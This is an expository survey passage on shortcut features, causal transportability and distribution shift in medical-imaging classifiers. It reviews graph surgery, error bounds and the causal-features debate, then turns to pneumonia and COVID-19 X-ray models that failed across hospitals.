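
*A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction* (Bellamy, Hernán and Beam, 2022) defines a shortcut feature by its open paths to the outcome. Its hypothetical example is a model that four hospitals have trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, for use at other hospitals. Lung opacity is a non-shortcut feature because every open path between it and the disease is the same at the new hospitals. A hospital's watermark is a shortcut feature because at least one open path between it and the disease differs there. The number of ribs is irrelevant because no open path connects it to the disease.

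With enough data, a model will learn to ignore the ribs. But the four hospitals' data can't separate the opacity from the watermark, since both predict the disease there. According to Bellamy and colleagues, this takes expert knowledge of how the data arose and of where people will use the model. They draw three ways in which a shortcut can arise:

- **The label affects the feature.** Patients with COVID-19 go to particular hospitals, and those hospitals print a watermark on their images.
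- **The label and the feature share a cause.** They vary together in training because of something that affects both, but in use this connection is missing.
- **The feature affects the label.** It does so in training but not in use.

They give no example of the last structure, but the earlier model of pneumonia deaths fits it, since asthma presumably improved survival by bringing patients extra hospital care. So a feature can be a shortcut even if it causes the label. The same watermark can also fit different diagrams. If sick people choose a hospital because they are sick, the label affects the feature, but if the hospital serves a district with more disease, the two share a cause.

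Bellamy and colleagues call their classification "qualitative" and "informal" because they do not define numerically when a path stays the same. They add that shortcut features would violate Correa and Bareinboim's conditions for transport. This is true of direct transport but not of transport in general, as the advert example shows. The new advert policy changes the path from format through age to sales, which makes the format a shortcut feature, but anyone who knows the policy can still compute the right prediction. Conversely, a non-shortcut feature such as the opacity can give wrong probabilities when the disease becomes rarer. The definition is therefore a better guide to which links are stable than to which predictions are right.

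Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) give a newer definition that uses no diagrams in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*. They study models that predict which optimisation algorithm will do best on a given problem, and they divide the input into a core part and a spurious part. In training, the spurious part gives information about the target even when the core part is known, but in use it gives none.

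This is more exact, and an analyst could test it with data from both settings. But it doesn't explain why the link disappeared, and it requires the link to disappear completely. A watermark that became a weaker or misleading clue would still carry information, so it wouldn't count as spurious. If the core part fully determines the label, no feature can count as spurious, because other features can't add any information.

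### Graph surgery

*Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) introduces the *graph surgery estimator* for cases where developers know which mechanism will vary between hospitals but not how it will vary. Its example is a model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves the pain. Smoking, which is unrecorded, causes cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin. Prescribing habits differ between hospitals, so a selection node points at aspirin.

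The usual remedy is to drop features until the remaining ones predict equally well everywhere, but here that removes every feature. Aspirin is a collider on the path S → aspirin ← smoking → cancer, so using it as a feature opens the path. Using pain also opens the path, because aspirin affects pain. The only stable option is to predict the overall cancer rate for every patient.

Graph surgery keeps both features but treats aspirin as if someone had assigned it, which deletes the arrows into it:

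P(cancer|pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) P(pain|cancer, aspirin)

Neither factor on the right depends on who prescribes aspirin to whom. The general procedure is as follows:

1. Draw the selection diagram, and replace each unrecorded common cause with a two-headed arrow between the variables it affects.
2. List the recorded variables that selection nodes point at. These are the *mutable* variables.
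3. For each possible subset of the other features, write down the probability of the label given that subset and do(mutable variables).
4. Use an identification algorithm to check whether the training data determine this probability, and discard it if they do not.
5. Fit the remaining candidates and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out source data. If there are none, report failure.

Suppose that half of the patients smoke, and that 40% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have cancer. Among patients on aspirin, 40% of those with cancer and 10% of the others have chest pain. The training hospital gives aspirin to 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers, while a new hospital does the reverse. A patient on aspirin with chest pain then has a 67% chance of cancer at the training hospital and a 43% chance at the new one. Graph surgery estimates this chance at 57% wherever it is trained.

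This figure would be correct if doctors prescribed aspirin without regard to smoking, but it is wrong at both hospitals. Graph surgery is 10 points too low at the training hospital and 14 points too high at the new one, whereas an ordinary model would be exactly right at the training hospital and 24 points too high at the new one. Graph surgery is stable in the sense that its answer doesn't depend on prescribing habits, but it is less accurate at the training hospital.

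The method can also handle changes in the rate of cancer, where dropping features can never produce a stable model. It then leaves out P(cancer) and uses only P(pain|cancer, aspirin). For the same patient this gives 80%, which is right only if half of all patients have cancer.

Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the procedure returns only stable estimators, that it finds a stable estimator of the type it searches for whenever one exists, and that it succeeds on strictly more problems than dropping features does. In their simulations of the aspirin example, the procedure's error stayed flat as prescribing habits changed, while ordinary regression's error grew quickly. Ordinary regression was more accurate, however, when conditions were close to those in training.

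Their test on real data was less decisive. They predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, training on three seasons and testing on the fourth, in each of two years. Graph surgery had the lowest error of four methods in three of the eight tests. They suggest that it tends to win when ordinary regression does badly, and it did win three of the four tests on seasons 3 and 4. But in the test where ordinary regression had its highest error, 47.7, graph surgery did even worse, at 54.8. They guessed the diagram, so we can't tell from these results whether the method or the diagram was at fault.

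Image models face an earlier obstacle. The procedure needs variables like "aspirin" that someone has named and recorded, and an X-ray supplies only pixels.

### Bounding the error of a predictor

For cases where nothing useful is transportable, *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) calculates an upper limit on a given predictor's expected error in the target. The limit holds for every causal model that fits both the diagram and the source data.

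When variables have few values, a finite set of probabilities can describe every possible population. If a feature and a label are both binary, the label can depend on the feature in only four ways: it is always 0, always 1, the same as the feature, or the opposite. Combined with the feature's two values, this gives eight cases, so eight probabilities describe any such population. The analyst sets the corresponding probabilities equal across populations that share a mechanism, then searches for the values that maximize the model's error. For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues use neural networks to represent the mechanisms. They also alternate this search with retraining to find the predictor with the smallest worst-case error.

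Such limits can be useful even with no target data. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) considers a feature and a label with an unrecorded common cause, and two sources of data. One source differs from the target in the feature's mechanism, and the other differs in the label's. P*(y|x) is not transportable, but data from the sources limit it to a range. A predictor chosen for the worst case in that range beats one fitted to a small target sample, though the advantage disappears with a larger sample. The range may be too wide to help if the label's mechanism can change and no source shares the target's version of it, as with buying behaviour in the advert example.

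Jalaldoust and colleagues also construct an example in which the causal predictor is far from the best. The label is 1 if an odd number of ten binary causes are 1, except that a hidden factor flips it in 20% of cases. A feature W reveals the hidden factor almost perfectly in the two sources but is pure noise in the target. Another feature, Z, is an effect of the label: it copies the label 90% of the time and copies W otherwise. The errors of three predictors are:

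| Predictor uses | Source 1 | Source 2 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The ten causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The predictor with the lowest error in the first source performs close to chance in the target. The causal predictor is perfectly stable, but it always misses the cases that the hidden factor flips. Z comes after the label, so it reflects those flips too. Z does not cause the label, but its mechanism is the same in all three populations, and predicting from it is nearly as accurate as possible in each.

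### Should a model use only causal features?

A sound argument supports using only causal features. If the same mechanism produces the label from its causes everywhere, and all those causes are recorded, then P(y|causes) is the same everywhere, even if other features change. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states as a theorem that a predictor using only "causally invariant" features has the lowest possible error in the worst environment, and that any predictor using environment-specific spurious features does worse.

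The theorem is about the worst case, which depends on what changes are possible, as Z shows. Relying on Z would be dangerous if its mechanism could change arbitrarily. Because it can't, avoiding Z multiplies the target error by five. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2023) explicitly reject the belief that causal features are always desirable and spurious ones always dispensable in *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization*.

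Stable features can become unstable when a model summarises them. Suppose two risk factors cause a disease, and the first alone gives a 60% risk while the second alone gives 20%. A model can predict equally well anywhere if it is given which factors a patient has, but not if it is given only the number of factors, because the risk for patients with exactly one can be anywhere between 20% and 60%, depending on which factor is more common locally. This matters for neural networks that classify images, because they compress each image into a much shorter summary before classifying it.

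#### The case for causal prediction in images

*Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition* (Mao, Xia and colleagues, 2022) applies the causal advice to photographs. In its diagram, a hidden concept, such as "waterbird", affects both the image x and the label y, and the image also affects the label because a person looks at it to choose the label. Backgrounds differ between populations, so a selection node S points at the image. Conditioning on the image opens the path S → image ← concept → label, so P(y|x) does not transport. Setting the image deletes the arrows into it, so P(y|do(x)) does transport.

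Unfortunately, images and labels alone do not determine P(y|do(x)). Mao and colleagues therefore add three assumptions: an image divides into causal and spurious factors, the network's internal summary r keeps all the causal ones, and the classifier takes the causal factors from r and the spurious ones from a second image x'. Then

P(y|do(x)) = Σr P(r|x) Σx' P(y|r,x') P(x')

In practice, the classifier combines the summary of the test image with small patches from a randomly chosen training image. The patches mostly show colour, texture and background. The program repeats this with 256 training images and averages the predictions, so that no single background favours one label.

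On handwritten digits whose colours changed between training and testing, ordinary training scored 99.5% on familiar data and 8.3% on the new colours, while the causal method scored 82.9% and 51.4%. On photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, the causal method raised accuracy in the group with the lowest accuracy from 52.0% to 77.9%, slightly above a method that needed background labels. Its gains over ordinary training on sketches of everyday objects ranged from 1 to 8.5 points across six pretrained networks.

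These gains are substantial, but they are weaker evidence for the causal formula than they seem. Mao and colleagues also tested a version with the same architecture and training that made one prediction per image instead of averaging over many. It scored 38.8% on the digits and 71.6% on the birds, so about 70% and 75% of the improvement, respectively, came without the averaging that is supposed to turn a prediction into a causal effect.

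The method also depends on the causal direction between image and label. An image can affect the label an annotator assigns, but it doesn't affect whether the patient has the disease. If the label is the disease itself, P(y|do(x)) is therefore the overall rate of disease, and a model that estimated it correctly would predict the same probability for every patient.

#### The case against

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested the advice on 16 classification tasks with tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task divided naturally into domains, so they could train models in some domains and test them in another. They used published research to sort the features. A feature was causal if it almost certainly affected the label and it was hard to argue that the label affected it. A feature was arguably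 causal if it was causal, if it and the label might affect each other, or if an effect was plausible but uncertain. A feature was anti-causal if the label almost certainly affected it.

In the diabetes task, for example, where the domains were racial groups, the causal features included education and former smoking. Obesity was arguably causal because it raises the risk of diabetes, although insulin treatment can also increase weight. High blood pressure was anti-causal.

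Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison. In all 16 tasks, models using every available feature had the best accuracy both in and out of the training domains, within the margin of error. Models using only the causal features had the worst accuracy, and in seven tasks they often did little more than predict the most common label. Causal features also did not reduce the drop in accuracy between domains. In all five tasks with anti-causal features, adding these to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain. Causal training methods, including invariant risk minimisation, did no better than ordinary models using the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks where they could be tried.

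Because they might have misclassified some features, Nastl and Hardt also tried removing or adding single features and testing 500 random subsets per task. Subsets beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether a pupil would answer a question correctly. The successful subsets all left out the skill the question tested, which is almost certainly a cause.

#### What each side can reply

Defenders of causal prediction can argue that the theory is about worst-case performance, and these were ordinary cases. Nastl and Hardt agree that their results do not contradict the theory. In their own simulations, causal features did better only when the shift was strong. The argument for stability also requires all the causes, and the causal sets were very small. The set for hospital mortality contained 5 of 7,491 features.

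Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) develop this last point in *When Shift Happens*. If a hidden common cause of the features and the label becomes more or less frequent, even the relation between the label and its recorded causes can change. A non-causal feature may then improve predictions by serving as a proxy for the hidden cause. They simulated environments that differed in a hidden cause, but in each one the outcome rose with a given feature. A model trained on that feature alone learned that the outcome fell as the feature rose. Adding a feature that tracked the hidden cause made the model's predictions in new environments more accurate.

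Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, concede that ordinary training often beats invariant methods on realistic benchmarks, both because invariant features usually can't be identified from the available sources and because they may predict poorly in the particular target. In their skin-cancer example, one symptom varies with skin tone and another might not vary at all. If the second symptom doesn't vary, a model that uses it along with the causes is as stable as one that uses the causes alone, and probably more accurate.

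For linear regression, a few labelled cases from the target population can be enough to choose between candidate sets of features. The number needed is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in target error between the candidates. With far fewer cases, no method can choose reliably. Large shifts between populations tend to make Δ large, so causal knowledge helps most when the populations differ greatly.

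Sceptics can answer that developers rarely know in advance whether a shift will be large. Nastl and Hardt say the burden is on those who recommend causal methods to produce real benchmarks on which these methods win. Their study covers only tabular data, but they cite an earlier comparison on image datasets in which no special method consistently beat ordinary training. They also mention promising results for causal methods on photographs of wild animals.

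Transport theory supports relying on a feature if the mechanisms linking it to the label are the same in the target. On this evidence, using only causal features is poor general advice, because it excludes useful effects of the label, such as Z, and can include shortcuts, such as asthma. A developer who expects extreme changes and has recorded the main causes still has good reason to prefer the causes.

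### A learner can prefer a shortcut it does not need

Transportability is a property of distributions, so it doesn't determine which features a fitted model relies on. A model can fail even if P(y|x) is exactly the same in the training and target environments. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies tasks with a *perfect stable feature*, one that fully determines the label everywhere. In bird photographs, for instance, the bird's body determines whether it is a waterbird. A model that had learned P(y|x) would ignore the background, but ordinary training produces models that use it.

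They reproduced this with a linear model, 1,000 training examples and 300 inputs. One input was equal to the label. Another was a shortcut that agreed with the label in 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples, and its values were ten times as large. The other 298 inputs were random noise. The model classified every training example correctly but fewer than 40% of the test examples. Its test accuracy was still below chance after 50,000 passes through the data.

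This happens because training favours some of the rules that fit the data over others. An example's *margin* is, roughly, how far the model's output lies on the correct side of the boundary. With the usual loss function, a linear model that can separate the classes moves towards the *max-margin* solution, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. The shortcut's values are ten times as large as the perfect feature's, so a weight of 0.1 on the shortcut changes the output as much as a weight of 1 on the perfect feature.

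The shortcut gets a tenth of the training examples wrong, but the model can fit those by memorising their noise. Fitting the training data this way can require smaller weights than using the perfect feature. Memorised noise doesn't help with new examples. The model was right on about 90% of test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% of those where it did not.

Puli and colleagues prove that max-margin models depend more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature if the shortcut is reliable enough in training, its values are large enough and there are enough noisy inputs. The proof covers models with fewer parameters than examples, as well as the larger models that researchers often blame for such failures. Puli and colleagues propose loss functions that penalise margins both above and below a threshold, which pushes all the margins towards the same value. In the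 linear task, a model with fewer inputs than examples must use only the perfect feature if its margins are all equal. The new losses also reduced shortcut learning in several image and language tasks, without requiring shortcut labels.

This account conflicts with that of Mao and colleagues, who hold that P(y|x) changes with the backgrounds in the same bird photographs. Puli and colleagues hold that it stays the same and that the model learns the wrong rule in training. For clear photographs, Puli and colleagues seem to be right. If the bird is recognizably a duck, the probability that it is a waterbird is 1 whether the background is land or water. Mao and colleagues' diagram suits ambiguous images, where knowing which birds and backgrounds usually appear together could change the answer. Their method may still help with clear photographs, but it would do so by changing how the model learns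 rather than by correcting a probability that failed to transport.

Measuring reliance requires changing the input and observing the model. Tanaka and colleagues do this with models that predict how well optimisation algorithms perform. The algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching those values without reordering them leaves performance the same but changes many of the features that a model uses to predict it. One model explained 85% of the variation in performance on the original problems and 23% on the stretched ones. A model restricted to features that stretching does not affect explained 45% on both. Since the algorithms' performance had not changed, the first model's drop must have come from its reliance on the altered features.

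In chest X-rays, a failure of transport and a learner's preference for shortcuts can occur together. An opacity does not fully determine the diagnosis, so in a pooled dataset the hospital's mark adds information about the disease, and even a perfect estimate of P(y|x) would use it. A network may also give the mark more weight than that information justifies because the mark is easy to learn.

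## Pneumonia models moved between hospitals

Zech and colleagues tested their pneumonia networks on pooled images and also at each hospital separately, so their results show where the pooled model's advantage came from. They gathered 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American hospital systems:

| Hospital system | X-rays | Patients | Mean age | X-rays with a pneumonia label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
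| NIH | 112,120 | 30,805 | 47 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 12,904 | 63 | 34.2% |
| Indiana | 3,807 | 3,683 | 50 | 1.0% |

They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They then compared each network's AUC on new patients from its own hospitals with its AUC elsewhere:

| Trained on | AUC at home | AUC elsewhere | Significant drop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai) | Yes |
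| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 (Indiana) | No |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH) | Yes |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 (Indiana) | No |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) | Yes |

Only 39 of Indiana's X-rays had a pneumonia label, so the AUCs there are imprecise. The two non-significant results are weak evidence that those networks' performance did not drop.

### What the pooled AUC measured

An AUC depends on how a model ranks pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. In roughly 73% of these pairs in the pooled test set, the sick patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one is from the NIH. A model can rank all of those pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues tried a rule that ignored the image and scored each patient by the hospital's pneumonia rate, and it had an AUC of 0.861.

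That rule is useless within one hospital, because it gives every patient the same score. The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone, about the same as the AUCs of the networks trained at only one of them. Its AUC of 0.815 in Indiana was therefore no worse than its AUC within either training hospital. Most of the fall from 0.931 arose because telling the hospitals apart also raised the AUC on the pooled test, so the fall does not show that the network became worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

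A network trained at one hospital can't learn differences between two, so the drops between the NIH and Mount Sinai need another explanation. The Mount Sinai network's drop probably came partly from the NIH test set being harder. Even the network trained at the NIH scored only 0.750 on NIH patients, compared with 0.717 for the Mount Sinai network.

### Hospital identity as a feature

The network that identified hospitals also correctly classified 95.6% of Indiana's images. It could identify a hospital without the metal token. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

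The same problem can occur within a single hospital. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency-department ones without error in 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored in inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images afterwards. Pneumonia rates also differed, at 41.1% for inpatients and 32.8% for emergency patients.

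To find out whether networks exploit such differences, the researchers built five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Overall, 5% of patients in every dataset had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. Their preprint gives the results in full:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at home | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
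| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

An imbalance in either direction raised the AUC at the training hospitals, and all four gains were significant. In the balanced dataset the hospitals were presumably just as easy to recognise, but recognising them didn't help, and the network did about as well in Indiana as at the training hospitals. A visible hospital mark therefore creates a shortcut only if it also predicts the label.

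The evidence that imbalance harmed performance in Indiana is weaker. The 95% confidence interval for the balanced dataset (0.645 to 0.819) overlaps with the interval for the dataset most skewed towards Mount Sinai (0.552 to 0.730). Zech and colleagues tested whether each network's home result differed from its Indiana result, but not whether the networks differed from one another. If the fall is real, the networks trained on imbalanced data were worse at ranking patients within a hospital. An easily learned hospital signal may have displaced the signs of disease during training, much as the shortcut displaced the perfect feature in the linear model of Puli and colleagues.

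### Where the gap in pneumonia rates came from

A hospital affects both how its X-rays look and how many of them have a pneumonia label. These arrows summarise the main routes:

- hospital → patient mix → pneumonia → changes in the lungs → image
- hospital → scanner, markers and file processing → image
- changes in the lungs → radiologist's report → label
- hospital → labelling rule → label

Two open paths through the hospital therefore connect the image's style to the label, one through its patients and the other through its labelling rule. *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) gives a simpler diagram for pneumonia X-rays, in which an unrecorded hospital department affects both the disease and the image's style.

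There is good evidence that the patients themselves differed. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all of Indiana's came from outpatients. The labelling rule can't easily explain the gap between Mount Sinai's own departments, because one program labelled both. Fluid around the lungs was about four times as common at Mount Sinai as at the NIH, but lung nodules were about a quarter as common. This pattern fits a population of acutely ill patients better than a generally looser labelling standard.

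Labelling probably also contributed. Mount Sinai's program marked an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a more liberal rule than the other hospitals used. The program itself does not seem to have inflated the rate, since people had marked 41 of its 122 test reports (34%) as positive by hand, though they may have applied the same liberal rule. If the department rates count X-rays, subtraction gives a rate of about 17% for Mount Sinai's remaining images. That is still far above the rate among Indiana's outpatients, and labelling differences could explain some of the excess.

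The hospitals' rates already differed before the data were pooled, but pooling turned this gap into a pattern that a network could learn. Most plausibly, the gap was partly real and partly due to labelling, in unknown proportions. Applying one labelling rule to all the reports would help separate the two. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* avoids this ambiguity in its own comparison by using datasets from Stanford and Boston that were labelled by the same algorithm.

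### Confounding or failure of transport?

Zech and colleagues describe the hospital signal as confounding, and their pooled data meet the formal definition. Suppose every Mount Sinai X-ray carries a distinctive token. In the pooled data, 34.2% of X-rays with this token have a pneumonia label, compared with 10.3% of all X-rays. As in the earlier prevalence example, that difference of about 24 percentage points is the confounding bias.

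However, this confounding bias does not explain the failure, because it is a difference between two quantities in the source population and is present even when the model works well. At Mount Sinai the token is a useful clue, because patients there are more likely to have a positive label. At a hospital with similar equipment and a 1% pneumonia rate, the same token would be badly misleading. The bias in the training data is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to predict where the model will fail. We can use a selection node pointing at the patient mix, because it marks the mechanism that differs in the target population.

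The term "confounding" also suggests the wrong remedy, removing all trace of the hospital. After that, the model's probabilities would still be wrong at a third hospital with a different pneumonia rate, as in the two-hospital example.

The predicted probabilities were badly calibrated at the new hospitals. Zech and colleagues report calibration slopes, which measure how fast the actual disease rate rises with the predicted one and should equal 1. The Mount Sinai network had a slope of 0.047 at the NIH, so its predictions varied far too much, while the NIH network had a slope of 10.4 at Mount Sinai, so its predictions varied far too little.

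In the five constructed datasets, the researchers chose patients by both hospital and diagnosis, so the link between hospital and pneumonia came at least partly from selection bias. When they made pneumonia more common among the NIH patients, they reversed the real relationship. The network still used the hospital signal, which is good evidence that networks exploit such a link, but the experiment doesn't show how the link arose in the original data.

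*Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (2020) has a similar mismatch between its title and its experiment. It describes two training sets in which 90% and 80% of the pneumonia patients came from the NIH and the rest from a hospital in Guangzhou, and a test set in which only 10% came from the NIH. The researchers' sampling created this link, too. Datasets whose cases and controls come from separate sources are an extreme version of the same design.

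### Correcting for a changed prevalence

If the source and target differ only in how common the disease is, P(x|y) is the same in both, and Bayes' rule gives a simple correction:

P\*(y|x) = P(y|x) w(y) / Σy' P(y'|x) w(y'), where w(y) = P\*(y) / P(y)

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that the same weights can be used to retrain a classifier. For a disease that is either present or absent, the correction multiplies the odds:

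target odds for this image = source odds for this image × (target odds of disease / source odds of disease)

Suppose the Mount Sinai network gives an image an 80% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 4 to 1. The overall odds of pneumonia are about 43 times lower at the NIH, so the corrected odds are 4 to 43, a chance of about 8.5%. The correction adds the same constant to the log-odds of every prediction. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) uses a sample of target patients with known outcomes to find the constant that makes the average prediction equal the observed prevalence.

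This correction doesn't change the order of patients' scores, so it leaves the AUC within a hospital unchanged. The AUC can therefore be used to test whether the hospitals differ only in prevalence. If they do, sick patients' images look the same in both places, and so do healthy patients' images. A network's AUC and its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it flags at a given threshold, should then be the same at both hospitals. The Mount Sinai network's AUC fell from 0.802 to 0.717 at the NIH, so prevalence can't have been the only difference.

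One likely reason is that pneumonia itself differed between the hospitals' patients. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* acknowledges that adjusting for disease prevalence is easy in simple models, but argues that the main difference between sites is the prevalence of the disease's causes. Pneumonia in an unstable inpatient may look different from pneumonia in an outpatient. Differences in scanners and labelling rules could also have changed P(x|y).

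For a network trained on pooled data, the correction can fail even if the disease looks the same everywhere. Suppose a sign is eight times as common in sick patients as in healthy ones. For an image with this sign and Mount Sinai's mark, the pooled network would give about an 81% chance of pneumonia. At a new hospital with the same mark but a 1% pneumonia rate, the correct probability is 7.5%. Correcting from Mount Sinai's own rate of 34.2% gives this answer, but correcting from the pool's overall rate of 10.3% gives 27%, because the network has already used the mark to raise its estimate. P(x|y) differs between the pool and the new hospital because the mark is more common among sick patients in the pool but appears on every X-ray at the new hospital.

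#### When the images change too

Developers often lack labels from the target hospital and have to estimate its prevalence from the model's predictions. A common method, expectation-maximisation (EM), alternates between correcting the predictions and re-estimating the prevalence from them. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) warns that EM may not converge on the right prevalence, even with unlimited data, if the model's initial probabilities were inaccurate.

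*Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) reports a case where the correction made classification worse. Networks trained to identify dividing cells in tissue images were tested on images from a scanner not used in training. The new scanner changed how many cells the networks classified as dividing. EM treated this as a change in prevalence and exaggerated it. For one network, the correction lowered the F1 score from 0.725 to 0.552. F1 combines the share of dividing cells found with the share of detections that were correct.

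Another remedy moved the threshold so that the network labeled the same share of cells as dividing that it had on the old scanners. This assumes that the images have changed but the prevalence of dividing cells has not. It raised the F1 score to 0.760 on the cells as they naturally occurred. When the researchers resampled the cells so that only 20% were dividing, it lowered the score from 0.609 to 0.566. The two remedies make opposite assumptions, so choosing between them requires knowing whether the images or the prevalence changed.

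Differences in labelling are even harder to correct. *Causality matters in medical imaging* distinguishes changes in how people label images from changes in how a disease appears in the body, and argues that neither can be corrected without strong assumptions. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) found that estimating prevalence did not reveal when the target's labelling standard omitted one of the classes. That information had to come from the dataset's documentation.

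### Newer tests across hospitals

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH X-rays and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The networks still ranked X-rays well. For one network, the average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 on the findings it shared with Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 on those it shared with Hanoi. Chapagai et al. suggest that the rise reflects cleaner labels, since five radiologists had agreed on each Hanoi label, whereas the NIH labels were extracted automatically from reports.

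Thresholds carried over much less well. At Stanford, the same network's sensitivity to fluid in the lungs fell from 42% to under 1%, although its AUC for that finding was still 0.83. Fluid was far more common in the Stanford test images (17%, compared with 2% at the NIH), but a change in prevalence alone would have left sensitivity unchanged, so the images or the labels must also have differed. Correcting for prevalence would have raised the network's estimates, but there is no reason to expect it to raise them by the right amount. Chapagai and colleagues recommend resetting thresholds on a local sample.

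Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, report much worse results. They trained seven kinds of network on each of four public datasets and tested them on all four. One network trained on NIH images had an average AUC of 0.921 on NIH images and 0.516 on Stanford images, barely better than guessing. They conclude that the pair of datasets matters more than the type of network. But Chapagai and colleagues also trained networks on NIH images and tested them on Stanford images, and performance fell little, so the hospitals alone can't explain the drop. The two studies used different radiographic findings, views and labels, and Rafferty and Rajan also removed some images from the more common classes.

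Rafferty and Rajan also trained a network that identified an image's dataset almost perfectly, and they warn that diagnostic models may exploit the same signals. But dataset identity can't have been the shortcut in their transfer tests, because each diagnostic network had trained on only one dataset. Differences between departments or patients within that dataset could still have been a shortcut. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) estimated each patient's chance of having a condition from what was known before the X-ray. When they used matching and reweighting to break the link between that estimate and the label, the models performed worse, even without a change of hospital.

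## COVID-19 detectors trained on assembled datasets

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers training detectors could find few X-rays of infected patients. They typically took these from new public collections and added X-rays of uninfected patients from older ones. This way of assembling the datasets largely created the link between disease and source, whereas Mount Sinai and the NIH had different pneumonia rates before anyone pooled their images.

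DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated what COVID-19 detectors learn. They designed a network typical of dozens of published ones and trained hundreds of variants on a dataset that copied the published approach. According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where they worked, the models did well on held-out images from the same dataset, but their accuracy fell by half on images from other hospital systems. Accuracy fell similarly for models trained on a second dataset, drawn from a single region. Using a single region doesn't prevent the drop if infected and uninfected patients still enter the dataset by different routes.

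They then used three methods to find the features behind the predictions. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect the output, sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the tokens marking the patient's left or right side, the image's corners and the diaphragm. Next, the researchers used generative networks to redraw uninfected patients' X-rays to look infected, and vice versa. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the redrawn images usually fooled the detectors. Finally, the researchers swapped the written text between infected and uninfected patients' X-rays and found that the detectors' performance depended on that text.

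The text swap is the most direct evidence of reliance because it changes only one feature of the image. A saliency map shows where a network is sensitive but not what it detects there. A redrawn image can differ from the original in many ways.

### How COVIDx was put together

Many published detectors were trained on COVIDx, a public dataset that combines several collections. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (Harkness, Hall and colleagues, 2021) traced its images to their origins. In the version the study used, every "normal" image and 4,305 of the 4,347 images labelled as other pneumonia came from one collection, which the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) had built from older NIH X-rays. The 3,027 COVID-19 images came from other collections, one of which had disk-shaped markers on its images.

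Later versions kept this pattern even in the test set. *COVIDx CXR-3* (Pavlova, Tuinstra and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset of 30,386 images from at least 51 countries. Its 200 infected test images came from an RSNA collection of COVID-19 patients, and its 200 uninfected ones apparently came from the older RSNA pneumonia collection. If so, a network could have scored 100% by telling the two collections apart, without detecting COVID-19. Five networks scored between 90% and 98% on this test.

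Harkness and colleagues retrained three published models on COVIDx. All three classified 86% to 88% of its test images correctly, but none exceeded 45% on images from outside the dataset, including images from a teaching hospital in Leeds. About 45% of the Leeds images showed COVID-19 patients, so labelling every Leeds image "COVID-19" would have matched the best model's accuracy there.

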